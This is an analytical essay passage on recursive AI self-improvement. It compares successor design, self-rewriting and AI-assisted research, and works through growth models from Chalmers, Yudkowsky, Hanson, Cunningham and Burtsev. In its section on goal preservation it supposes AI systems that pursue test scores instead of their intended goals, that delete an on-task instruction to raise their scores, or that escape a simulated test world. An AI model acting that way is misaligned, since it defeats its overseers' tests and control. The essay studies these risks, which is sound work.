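Chalmers still thinks the thesis is plausible, because fairly small differences in ability between people seem to produce huge differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is suggestive, but it compares people facing the same problems, so it doesn't show that ability would keep ahead of problems as they get harder, which the thesis requires. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the whole hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's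 defence fails to overcome the case for scepticism.

The argument would still work with a weaker thesis, though, one that holds for only one type of system and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. Chalmers also replaces the idea of a single quantity called intelligence with any ability that helps a system create others with more of the same ability, and suggests programming as a candidate. If programming ability explodes, skill at science might rise with it. Happiness probably wouldn't, although a brilliant designer might be able to build happy systems.

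In this form the argument no longer depends on a machine that surpasses every human. A system well below human level could start the chain if it were good enough at designing its successor. Chalmers doubts that such systems are easy to find, and says humans are still the clearest example of something that could start the chain.

The chain can also break because nobody builds the next system. Chalmers uses "defeater" for anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war, an accident or a shortage of energy. Prinz (2013) replies that the most serious problem is situational, because human life may end long before anyone creates a singularity.

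Other defeaters are motivational. People may decide not to build AI+, governments may forbid it, or the AI+ systems may not want successors. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to stop an explosion. He also notes that a single AI+ that badly wanted a successor could be enough to restart the process if it came first, but if other AI+ systems already existed, they might be able to restrain it. He suggests that people could use such a defeater deliberately, by building early systems that strongly dislike creating further systems, which would give people time to study each generation before deciding whether to make another.

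### Time spent waiting

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from what he calls a speed explosion, in which faster computers make faster designers, who make faster computers. He quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky, who later disowned it. In that version, once AIs reach human level, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

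This works only if every part of the cycle gets shorter. A cleverer designer may need less time to design its successor, but somebody still has to build it. Suppose the first successor takes 12 months to design, each later one takes half as long to design as the one before, and training always takes three months.

| Generation | Design (months) | Training (months) | Total elapsed (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
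| 1 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 24 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 34.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 3 | 38.25 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 3 | about 54 |

Ten generations take about 24 months of design and 30 months of training. The tenth takes 17 hours to design and three months to train. Any number of generations would fit into two years if training took no time, but three months of training for each one limits the pace to at most four a year.

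Progress could still be very fast. At four generations a year, the machines improve by 46% a year if each generation is 10% better than the last, and sixteenfold if each is twice as good. But with the delay, the numbers no longer reach infinity at a finite date. The delay also removes most of the benefit of designing faster, because after the first few generations there is hardly any design time left to save.

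Designers might learn to shorten the training. If each generation cut it by 10%, the total training time would never exceed 30 months for any number of generations. The explosion would then be possible again in theory, though training time can't keep shrinking forever. But better systems could also need longer training. If each run took 10% longer than the last, ten of them would take 48 months. This second case is closer to what Genewein and colleagues expect, with digital researchers waiting for larger and larger experiments.

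The example probably also overstates how quickly design would speed up. Designing a model today takes a lot of trial and error, and many of the trials are themselves training runs, so the design time wouldn't keep halving either.

### Whether the goals survive

Good's proviso was that the first ultraintelligent machine should be docile. But that machine soon becomes obsolete, and its successors work on principles that he said he couldn't guess. So the first machine also has to make its successor docile, and each successor has to do the same for the next.

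How hard it is to set a successor's goals depends on how the designer makes the successor. Chalmers points out that someone who programs an AI directly can write its goals into it, for example as a utility function. Someone who uses learning or evolution can only choose the starting point, the algorithm and the training conditions, and reward the behaviour they like. They don't directly control the result.

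Suppose a designer rewards a new system whenever it gives helpful answers. The system may end up with the goal of helping, or with the goal of getting high scores, using helpful answers as a means. Its behavior could be the same in both cases throughout training and differ only later, if a system with the second goal finds another way to get a high score. If the designer can't tell from the weights which goal the system has, it doesn't know what it has passed on. The designer may have been trained in the same way, in which case it can't identify its own goals either. Lermen adds that each generation would be setting tests for a more capable one, which makes it more likely that the new system finds ways to score well without doing what the tests were for.

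Even a small chance of failure adds up over a long chain of handovers. If each handover has a 99% chance of preserving the original goals, the chance that they survive 49 handovers is about 61%. At 95% per handover, it falls to about 8%. These figures hold only if the handovers are independent and equally risky, and both assumptions may be wrong. Later systems could be much better at alignment. But a system with the wrong goals would try to pass those on, so later skill doesn't undo an early mistake.

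Lermen expects that an AI rewriting itself would do better than one working on another system, because it would probably understand how its own preferences are encoded. This is plausible, but the two cases differ both in whether the AI works on itself and in whether it understands what it is working on.

Whether an AI's goals survive seems to depend almost entirely on whether it understands how they are encoded. An AI that fully understood this could write its goals into a successor about as reliably as it could keep them in itself. An AI that edits itself without this understanding can lose its goals without noticing. The self-editing agents in the last section could in principle delete an instruction that was keeping them on task, see their test scores go up and carry on. So the contrast between rewriting oneself and building a successor is best taken as a claim about how likely each is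 to come with understanding. A system can train a successor without understanding either itself or the successor, but the deep kind of self-rewriting Yudkowsky had in mind is impossible without understanding.

An AI that knows where its goal is stored may still change that goal by accident when it rewrites other parts of itself. For example, an AI whose code contains an instruction to keep people safe might rewrite the part that recognises objects, taking care to leave the instruction alone. The new recogniser could be better overall but sort objects differently, so that it no longer counts someone under a blanket as a person. The instruction would then mean something different, even though its wording was the same. To prevent this, the AI would have to predict how a more capable version of itself would apply its goals, which is much harder than finding and protecting a line of code.

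Chalmers also considers whether a more intelligent system might examine the goals it inherited and reject them. This could happen if Immanuel Kant was right that some values are more rational than others, and if intelligence brings rationality with it. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's opposite view, that a system with any level of intelligence can have any values, but he isn't certain. If Kant was right, perfect copying wouldn't preserve the goals, although the new ones might be better.

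One advantage of designing a successor is that the older system still exists when the new one is ready, so it can test the new one before handing anything over. A program that overwrites itself has no older version left to run such a test, unless it kept a backup. Chalmers recommends that people do something similar by first running early AI systems in a simulated world and watching what they do. He thinks this is worth trying with AI and AI+ but almost certainly hopeless with AI++, which would work out how to get released. An older AI testing a much more intelligent successor would face the same problem.

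Preserving a system's goals is good only if they were the right ones. If a system values scientific progress and is indifferent to people, perfect self-understanding would keep it that way. Chalmers expects that humans would not survive this in the long run. People might even be better off if a system with bad goals were clumsy at passing them on to its successor, though it would be unwise to rely on that.

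An AI that cares about its goals and knows it can't pass them on has a reason not to build a successor. That would be a motivational defeater, and a more sensible motive than the one in Good's science fiction story. It may not offer much protection, because the AI might wrongly believe it had found a way to pass on its goals, or its operators might tell it to go ahead anyway. Chalmers describes a crisis in which saving the world requires a powerful successor immediately, and there is no time to get its values right.

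### Systems that do part of the job

Nobody has built the chain that Chalmers describes, but engineers have built several systems that do some of the work of designing another one.

In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, two researchers at Google, used one neural network to design others, an approach that became known as neural architecture search. The designing network, called the controller, produced a description of an image-recognition network, including the sizes of its filters and the connections between its layers. An ordinary program built that network, trained it on a standard set of small photographs and measured its accuracy on photographs it hadn't seen. An algorithm then adjusted the controller's weights to make designs like the accurate ones more likely. The search tested 12,800 designs, using up to 800 graphics chips at a time, and the best of them rivalled the best networks designed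 by people.

People had chosen the task, the available parts, the training method and the measure of success. They also tuned the winning design's training settings after the search. In a 2017 follow-up, the controller designed only a small block, and people decided how to stack copies of it into a full network. Blocks found using small photographs also worked well on a much larger and harder collection of photographs.

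The controller designed a network that could recognise photographs, which the controller couldn't do itself. But that network couldn't design other networks, so it could never become the next controller, and the process stopped after one step. In Chalmers's terms, the ability that improved wasn't one that amplifies itself.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, comes closer to a loop. Its Gemini language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve worked on part of the software used to train Gemini itself. It found a better way to break up large matrix multiplications on Google's chips, which made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

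The difference between those two numbers means that the operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time. This result is a good example of a weak link in a loop. In the worked example above, cutting the training time by 1% in each generation would reduce the ten-generation total from 30 months to a little under 29.

Gemini models had helped to train later Gemini models, which is a step towards designing a successor. Their help made training cheaper but did not make the trained model more intelligent. People picked the problem, supplied the test, decided to use the result and did most of the other work of producing the next Gemini. The cycle repeated only when Google trained a new model.

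More recent agents train models themselves. Schmid describes an agent that ran about 700 experiments on nanochat, a small chatbot project. It changed the training code, started the runs and read the results. In an experiment by Hebbar and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved from editing another model's scaffold to training that model's weights. Both agents had more freedom than the 2016 controller, which could only choose from a list of options. People still supplied the starting code or model, the measure of success and the computing power.

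Neither agent produced its own successor. The goal of the nanochat runs was a model at the level of GPT-2, which is far too weak to do AI research, and nobody replaced Claude with the model it had trained.

Scale is the other problem. An agent can try 700 changes to nanochat because the models are small, and even a full run takes only about two hours. If each run took three months, 700 consecutive runs would take 175 years. An AI designing a serious successor would therefore have to test ideas on small models and hope they carry over to large ones, as human researchers do. The nanochat agent found about 20 changes that improved a small model, and all of them carried over to a larger one. That is encouraging, but even the larger model only matched GPT-2.

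## AI that contributes to research led by people

In the nanochat and criminal-law experiments, people ran the project and an AI did part of the work. This kind of help can still compound, because a better AI gives people more help in building the next one. But people have used ordinary computers to build better computers for decades without causing an intelligence explosion, and in 2008 Yudkowsky tried to explain why.

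### Engelbart and the tools that make tools

In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart published a report called *Augmenting Human Intellect*, by which he meant "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation" (quoted in Nielsen, 2015). He had in mind a whole way of working rather than isolated tricks, with people combining their hunches and trial and error with better concepts, notation, methods and electronic aids. Engelbart was early to this idea. Sitaker (2018), in *Commentaries on reading Engelbart's "Augmenting Human Intellect"*, points out that Ivan Sutherland wrote Sketchpad, the program that introduced graphical user interfaces, in the same year.

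Engelbart's laboratory went on to invent the computer mouse, and it used its own tools to build the next ones. If better tools made the group better at making tools, progress might feed on itself without any artificial intelligence. (The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later called this route intelligence amplification.)

Yudkowsky replied on 26 November 2008 with a post called "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". According to the summary in *SEQ RERUN Engelbart*, he accepted that the mouse made people more productive, but not that it made them much better at finding ways to become still more productive. He later compared using skill to gain more skill with buying bonds for the interest. Engelbart's bonds, like EURISKO's, paid a low rate of interest, which didn't buy many more bonds.

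Some readers thought he was underrating computers. A commenter on *Recursion Magic* asked whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Another reader thought Engelbart had pretty much succeeded, if you count the internet and search engines as the tool he was trying to build. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle the argument, because computers could have helped research enormously in total even if each improvement in computers sped up the next only a little.

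### The Intel test

Yudkowsky proposed a way to tell a strong loop from a weak one in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (5 December 2008). He imagined a friend who earns $100,000 a year, buys one bond that pays $500 a year and thinks he has discovered compound interest. The test is to give the friend $10,000 and watch his income. If he buys $100 of bonds every year regardless, the windfall makes no lasting difference. If he invests half of any money he finds, he buys $5,000 of bonds and his income rises by $250 a year, part of which goes into more bonds.

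Yudkowsky then applied the same test to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles regularly (every 18 months, by his figure). He was answering a commenter, Tim Tyler, who according to Yudkowsky kept insisting that Moore's Law is already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Tyler replied that he hadn't written the exact sentence Yudkowsky attributed to him but was happy to defend it.

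Suppose engineers at Intel, the chip maker, had to work with computers from 1998. How much longer would they take to develop the next generation of chips? Or suppose they received computers from 2018, in sealed boxes so they could use the speed but not copy the technology. How much sooner would they finish?

Yudkowsky guessed that little would change either way. The doubling time might be 19 months in one case and 17 in the other. Ten years of doubling every 18 months makes computers about a hundred times more powerful, so on his guess a hundredfold increase in computing power would speed up chip progress by about 6%. He doubted that a lack of computing power held the engineers back, since Intel probably spent far more on salaries and factories than on computers for its own use. But he admitted he didn't work there and invited anyone who did to correct him.

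A former Intel employee named Jed, who had spent two years in the part of the company that developed manufacturing processes, replied in the comments. He thought the relationship between computing power and progress was probably close to linear. For example, the slowest paths through a chip limit its speed, and engineers find those paths by simulating the physics of the chip. With a better simulation, they can leave a smaller margin for error.

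When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Jed guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He was less sure about the manufacturing process, which determines how small the parts of a chip can be. Much of the work on it is physical experiments, so he assumed, very conservatively, that faster computers would not speed it up at all.

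On Jed's cautious assumption, computers from 2018 would let Intel try many more radical designs and get more out of each transistor, but would leave Moore's Law roughly where Yudkowsky put it. Moore's Law counts transistors, and the manufacturing process limits how many fit on a chip.

Old computers would do more damage. Jed said that chips had become hundreds of times more complex while design cycles stayed about the same length, so the extra computing power had gone into coping with the complexity. With much less computing power, engineers would have to be extremely conservative and would produce new designs much more slowly. The two halves of the test can therefore produce different results, because engineers may be unable to manage without a tool and still gain little from a better one. Yudkowsky said he'd had no idea that chip design depended so heavily on simulating physics.

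Tyler objected for a different reason. He agreed that Intel's chips had only a minor direct effect on productivity inside Intel, but he thought this was the wrong thing to calculate. The chips also help people elsewhere to write software, design other parts of computers and put information online, and Intel's engineers use all of that. A test that changes only the computers on their desks leaves out these indirect effects, so it probably understates how much Intel's chips help it design better ones. It could still be a good test of whether one company could pull far ahead of everyone else, which was what Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about.

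### Engineers who run on their own chips

Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if the engineers were uploads, human minds running as software on the chips. In this scenario, the rest of the economy also runs on the chips, and everyone has robotic hands and eyes that speed up along with their thoughts.

In the ordinary world the speed of computers, *s*, grows exponentially with time:

s = e^t

But time on the calendar doesn't improve chips. Yudkowsky assumed that what counts is how much time the engineers experience while they work, which he called *y*. For human engineers *y* and *t* are the same, so the historical record can't tell the two apart. For uploads they differ, because an upload on a computer that is twice as fast experiences two years in one. The rate at which experienced time passes is then the speed of the computers, which depends on how much experienced time has gone into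 improving them:

dy/dt = s = e^y

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where *C* is a constant, and *y* reaches infinity when *t* reaches *C*. This is a speed explosion like the one Chalmers describes, except that the first doubling takes 18 months, so all the doublings would take 36 months. Real chips have physical limits, so the doublings would eventually stop.

In the same test, uploads given chips from six doublings in the future, but not the knowledge of how to make them, would progress 64 times faster. Yudkowsky guessed that Intel's human engineers would gain 6% from an even larger gift. A problem that would hold up human engineers for ten years would take uploads running 64 times faster about eight weeks to solve.

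Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and not very interesting, because it was about faster minds and he cared about smarter ones. A chimpanzee with a hundred years to think still can't do what a person can do in less time. The scenario's result also depends on everything running on the chips. If the robots didn't speed up as fast as the minds, the engineers would spend most of their time waiting for them, and Yudkowsky said the equation should then use the rate of progress in robots instead. One commenter added that chip factories are very expensive, which limits how much designing chips faster would help.

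The equation has another problem, which follows from Tyler's objection. The historical curve e^t comes from engineers whose computers were improving the whole time. If those computers helped as much as Jed said, feedback already caused part of the recorded growth, and engineers with fixed tools would have made slower progress. Putting the historical curve into the new equation therefore counts the feedback twice.

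Research with AI is somewhere between the two cases. Someone who asks an AI system to fix a bug is like an Intel engineer using a computer. An agent that plans and runs its own experiments is closer to an upload, since it runs on the technology it is improving. But faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run, so the agent would have to wait for its experiments, as uploads would have to wait for slow robots.

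### The argument over the word "recursive"

Hanson thought that Yudkowsky was using "recursive" in two ways. In his comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson said the word could mean that growth accelerates, in which case it was an open question whether any particular scenario was recursive, even one where sped-up people research how to speed up. It could also mean that several things encourage each other's growth in a loop. By the second definition, Tyler was right about Moore's Law, but it was an open question whether the loop would accelerate, and Hanson had already pointed out that some loops don't.

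Yudkowsky said he meant neither. "Adding a recursion" referred to the change of equation in his earlier essay, from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y). He agreed that this needn't lead to runaway growth. He said that most AIs wouldn't take off, and that if returns diminished enough, the recursive version would be slower than the original.

Hanson asked how Engelbart could be "not recursive enough", since you have either made this change to the equation or you haven't. He also noticed that Yudkowsky used no differential equations in discussing Intel and seemed to be talking about loops again.

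Yudkowsky returned to his test of whether giving Intel much more or much less computing power would change its progress tremendously or have "only small fractional effects". If the effect was small, he said, something else had to explain why Moore's Law was exponential. Perhaps Intel spent whatever it took to reach the next multiple. Hanson replied that he didn't know where to draw the line between "fractional" and "tremendous". One might define the distinction in a very simple model, but he didn't see how to extend that definition to realistic ones.

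Hanson was right that the meaning kept shifting. The test was probably the most useful of the definitions, because someone could at least try to carry it out. But its result is a number, and Yudkowsky never said how large that number had to be.

His alternative explanation of Moore's Law has held up fairly well. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort keeps rising in a range of industries while each unit of effort achieves less. Steady exponential progress can therefore come from ever larger spending, with little help from feedback.

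### Speeding up part of the work

Jed estimated that Intel designed chips hundreds of times faster but still had to wait for the manufacturing process. Similarly, whenever AI speeds up only one part of AI research, the other parts still limit how fast the research progresses.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and the team spends 25 of them writing code. An AI then makes coding instantaneous. The project still takes 75 days, so research is 100/75, or about 1.33, times as fast. If the AI instead makes 80 of the 100 days' work go ten times faster, those 80 days become 8. The other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days and research is about 3.6 times as fast. In general, if a share *p* of the work runs *s* times faster,

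overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.90 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 1.98 | 9.2 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, the share of the work it covers matters much more than its speed. A team that has AI doing half its work ten times faster would gain very little from making the AI even faster, but a lot from giving it more of the work. For the same reason, the share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor measure of how fast its research is going.

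The formula assumes that the team does one task after another and keeps the same mix of tasks. In real projects, the speed-up can be smaller. If the engineers were writing the code while they waited for a training run, instant coding may not save any time. If somebody has to spend ten days checking the AI's code, the project takes 85 days and the speed-up is only 1.18.

A team can also do better by changing what it works on. When writing code takes almost no time, researchers can try ideas that used to be too much trouble and choose projects that need a lot of code but few experiments. The 100-day project still takes 75 days, but it may no longer be the best way to make progress.

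Experiments are a likely bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and 10% on final training runs. AI can write the code for an experiment and read the results, but running the experiment still takes chips and time. It isn't clear how far cleverer researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate this from past spending was inconclusive.

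The algorithms that researchers are trying to improve can have bottlenecks too. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, training still needs half as much compute as before, so overall efficiency can at most double. This can also produce the spurts of progress that Cunningham and colleagues expect, with progress stalling unless AI also begins to improve the other process.

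None of these speed-ups is recursive. If AI makes research 3.6 times as fast and then stops improving, research simply continues at that speed. For recursion, better AI has to raise the speed-up further, and this gets harder as the work AI doesn't do takes up a larger share of the remaining time. If AI does 80% of the work, doubling its original speed makes research 67% faster, but going from ten to twenty times its original speed makes research only 17% faster.

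### When help becomes self-amplifying

Under the definition in *From Grind to Grasp*, a system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, and this must continue from one system to the next. More use of AI in research is therefore not enough, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also argues.

Cunningham and colleagues express this as the kind of number Hanson was asking for. Their threshold, the 15% gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, comes from requiring the product of three quantities to be more than 1.

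- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put both at a tripling each year, so the ratio is 1.
- **The response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5. This means that a model gains about 4.5 points on the index when algorithms become twice as efficient.
- **The response of research to capability** is how much research effort rises with each extra point. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they work out how large it would have to be. The answer is 1/6.5, or about 15%.

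When algorithms become twice as efficient, models gain 4.5 points. Because the return to research is 1, finding the next doubling at the same pace takes twice the research effort. If each point makes research 15% more productive, 4.5 points nearly double the effective effort, and the loop can roughly sustain itself. At 9% per point, their estimate for the period since coding agents appeared, effective effort rises by only about 47%, so more people and chips have to make up the difference.

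People can stay in charge of the research throughout. Cunningham and colleagues hold the number of researchers fixed without assuming it is zero. They also argue that full automation would not be sufficient, since progress could still slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

The 9% may be too high even if the engineers' reports of a fourfold gain are accurate. The engineers were describing their own productivity, and labour is only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, and nothing else changes, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by about 60% (the cube root of 4 is 1.59). Spread over the same 16 points, that is about 3% per point.

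But the threshold may also be too high. The figure of threefold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pre-training. Another estimate they list covers the whole process of making a model and puts the growth at tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still only triples each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% figure.

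Research effort has probably been growing faster than that lately, though, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. So the conclusion that the loop is currently too weak seems more likely than not, but it depends on estimates that differ by a factor of three.

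The calculation makes other assumptions that could matter as much. It treats AI's work and people's work as one pool of research effort, and so uses the record of human research to predict the results of AI research. It also treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues point to strong evidence against this: many past improvements in algorithms have helped mainly in very large models. If the same is true of future improvements, AI could find excellent algorithms that bring little benefit until someone builds more data centres.

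They also leave out the effect of revenue. Companies earn more from better AI and can spend the earnings on chips, which makes the next AI better still. This loop would make acceleration easier to sustain, but they expect it to be slower.

### The recursive reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold from a different direction. His measure works like the reproduction number of a disease, which is how many people each infected person goes on to infect. As with the feedback factor, the threshold is 1. For AI research, he defines

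R = χa / σ

Here *a* is how much a small improvement in AI raises the productivity of further research if nothing gets in the way. The share of that benefit that reaches the next system is *χ*, which he calls operational closure. The last term, *σ*, is how much harder the improvement makes further research by using up one of the easier ideas.

Suppose an improvement could make research 3% more productive, but half of the benefit is lost because some results fail their tests and others never make it into the next model. It also leaves the remaining problems 2% harder. Then R = 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75, and the effect fades over later rounds. If the company could use all of the benefit, R would be 1.5 and the effect would grow.

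The company could do this without removing its people. Burtsev stresses that closure is different from autonomy. A laboratory can have high closure if people check and adopt AI's results efficiently, while a fully automatic one can have low closure if most of its results are no good. On his account, AI's contribution to research can become self-amplifying while people still direct the work, and making an AI more independent may not bring this closer.

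Hiring more researchers or buying more chips makes progress faster, but in his basic model it doesn't change R. So the speed of progress isn't good evidence for or against self-amplification. Delay makes a loop just above the threshold even harder to spot. Suppose an improvement takes six months to lead to better research. If R is 1.5, the effect of an extra improvement doubles every ten months at best, no matter how many people and chips the company adds. If R is 1.06, it takes about six years to double.

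Burtsev also simulates what could happen over time, using a scale on which 0 is current capability and 1 is the limit of what present methods can achieve. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level competence, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. In the simulation, closure rises as AI improves, and research gets harder as capability approaches the limit.

| Gain *a* | Highest R | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
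|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev picked the values of *a* to produce different kinds of outcome and has no measurements of closure or of how quickly research gets harder. He chose the 24 years so that, without feedback, AGI would arrive in 2050, in line with one survey of experts.

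In the second row, feedback brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years, even though R never gets near 1. In the third row, R is above 1 only for a while and falls below it again well before AGI, but AGI still arrives in a little over half the time it would take without feedback. R falls in every row as the easy ideas run out, but this follows directly from the assumption of a fixed limit, so it isn't evidence that real research would behave the same way. A new method could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

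Burtsev's model also gives some support to Tyler. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to another 0.7 of an improvement at the same laboratory, and to 0.4 of an improvement at the other through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. On its own, each laboratory would be below the threshold. But if both make one improvement, each then gets 0.7 from its own and 0.4 from the other's, or 1.1 in total, so the pair is above the threshold. Someone who ran Yudkowsky's test on only one of the laboratories would conclude that the loop was too weak.

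No one has measured how strongly laboratories affect one another in this way. Cunningham and colleagues suggest tests that a single company could run. It could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. The answers would be guesses, as Yudkowsky's were about Intel, but the managers would be guessing about their own company.

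## Where early writers merged the three meanings and where they separated them

Anyone who wants to measure how much AI speeds up its own development has to decide first which process to measure. Most early writers never did. Some switched from one process to another within a sentence, though a few of the same writers distinguished the processes carefully when they wrote about weaker machines.

### Teaching a machine its own construction

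In 1962 Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and our ancestors had human form for only about a million of them, so he reasoned that a lizard was most of the way to a baby. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more than the lizard machine, and a small percentage more would buy "the baby Newton". People would then educate this machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

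That last step has elements of all three processes. The machine learns its own construction, which it would need to know to rewrite itself. The larger machine is a successor. People teach the machine and ask it for the design, so they still lead the research. But the machine never changes itself. It uses what it learns about itself to design another machine, so Good was describing successor design, with people in charge of at least the first round.

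The explosion in this essay also differs from the one in Good's 1965 paper, which was an explosion of intelligence itself. In 1962 he expected an "explosive development in science", and he explained in a note that he meant far faster than any science had developed before. A machine could speed up medicine that much without ever improving a machine. Good didn't say whether the explosive development in science depended on the larger machine.

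Something close to research contribution appears on its own earlier in the essay. Programmers had learned to combine elementary instructions into larger units and could change a program in minutes instead of weeks, so Good expected work on AI to grow exponentially for about eight years. Computers were helping people do AI research, but the tools weren't intelligent, and Good didn't connect this growth with the explosion.

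He also thought that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". If an old machine and its successor communicated that closely, it would also be a matter of definition whether the old one had designed a successor or enlarged itself.

Marvin Minsky, an American AI pioneer, was more exact. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints a passage he wrote for the magazine in September 1966. Minsky thought a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. With a model of its own workings, it could treat improving itself as another problem to solve. This is self-rewriting, and it is close to the memory example Yudkowsky gave 42 years later.

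Minsky distinguished this from what programs could do in 1966, when they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. That is neither self-rewriting nor successor design, because the program being improved is separate from the one improving it, and weaker.

Minsky was less precise about what would come next. Once people had programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", he expected "a rapid evolutionary process". Evolution works through generations of separate organisms, so the phrase suggests a line of successors. But in his next sentence, quoted in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), the machine improves "both itself and its model of itself", so he seems to have had a single machine in mind.

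He was right to mention the machine's model of itself. A machine that changed its memory but kept its old self-model would plan the next change from an outdated description. Each round therefore involves two jobs, changing the machine and updating its self-model, and the second may get harder. Yampolskiy points out that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. A system that can at first analyse itself completely might lose that ability as it grows more complex.

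### Successors, teams and chip design

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) used several of these ideas and switched freely between them. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge began with successor design. He saw no reason why progress driven by a greater intelligence wouldn't include the creation of still more intelligent entities, in even less time. He quoted Good's 1965 paragraph and thought Good had captured "the essence of the runaway".

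Later he wrote that intelligence amplification was probably a much easier route than AI, because the hardest problems are already solved in humans. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. Every improvement in people's access to information counted as progress in intelligence amplification, although it doesn't involve anyone rewriting their own code or building a successor.

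Vinge saw a kind of loop in which computers connected the people who kept them working. He thought the computer systems of 1993 would break under their own complexity if those people couldn't get help on USENET, an early network of discussion groups.

Vinge connects the two routes in a passage about how the Singularity might fail to happen. Some researchers suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most people believed, which would put the computers of the time as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would have very powerful computers but no way to improve them further. On this account, machines that can design their own successors will arrive only if computers first take over enough of the design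 work.

Chip designers did get that automation, but according to Jed, the former Intel employee, it mostly helped them cope with more complex chips. So engineers could meet Vinge's condition for decades without starting a runaway.

### How Good became a source for self-rewriting

In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, Yudkowsky warned that an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast. He thought the obvious reason was recursive self-improvement, citing Good's 1965 paper. He then described an AI that gets better at writing the cognitive functions "of an AI" and can therefore rewrite "its existing cognitive functions".

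The switch from "an AI" to "its" merges building a successor with self-modification. An AI skilled at writing minds in general could use that skill just as well to build a successor. To modify itself, it would also need to understand its own workings, which is a fairly small extra step for a seed AI made of readable code and a large one for a neural network.

Good's machines designed other machines, so he is an odd authority to cite for an AI that rewrites itself. But Yudkowsky kept crediting him with similar ideas, for example in a November 2008 comment reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book and in a 2010 paper with colleagues. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky moved partway back to Good's original idea.

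| Source | Wording | What gets better |
|---|---|---|
| Good's 1965 paper | "could design even better machines" | A separate machine |
| Yudkowsky's 2006 draft | "rewrite its existing cognitive functions" | The AI itself |
| Yudkowsky's 2008 comment | "a smart mind making itself even smarter" | The mind itself |
| Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2010 | "to make themselves smarter" | The machines themselves |
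| Yudkowsky's 2013 report | "build a smarter version of itself" | Either |

This distortion is mild, because a citation in brackets credits someone only with the general idea of a runaway, and Good did allow that a machine unwilling to build its replacement could enlarge itself instead. But the wording affects what people watch for. Someone who knew Good only from the middle three rows would look for a program that alters its own files, whereas Good expected a machine to design new machines.

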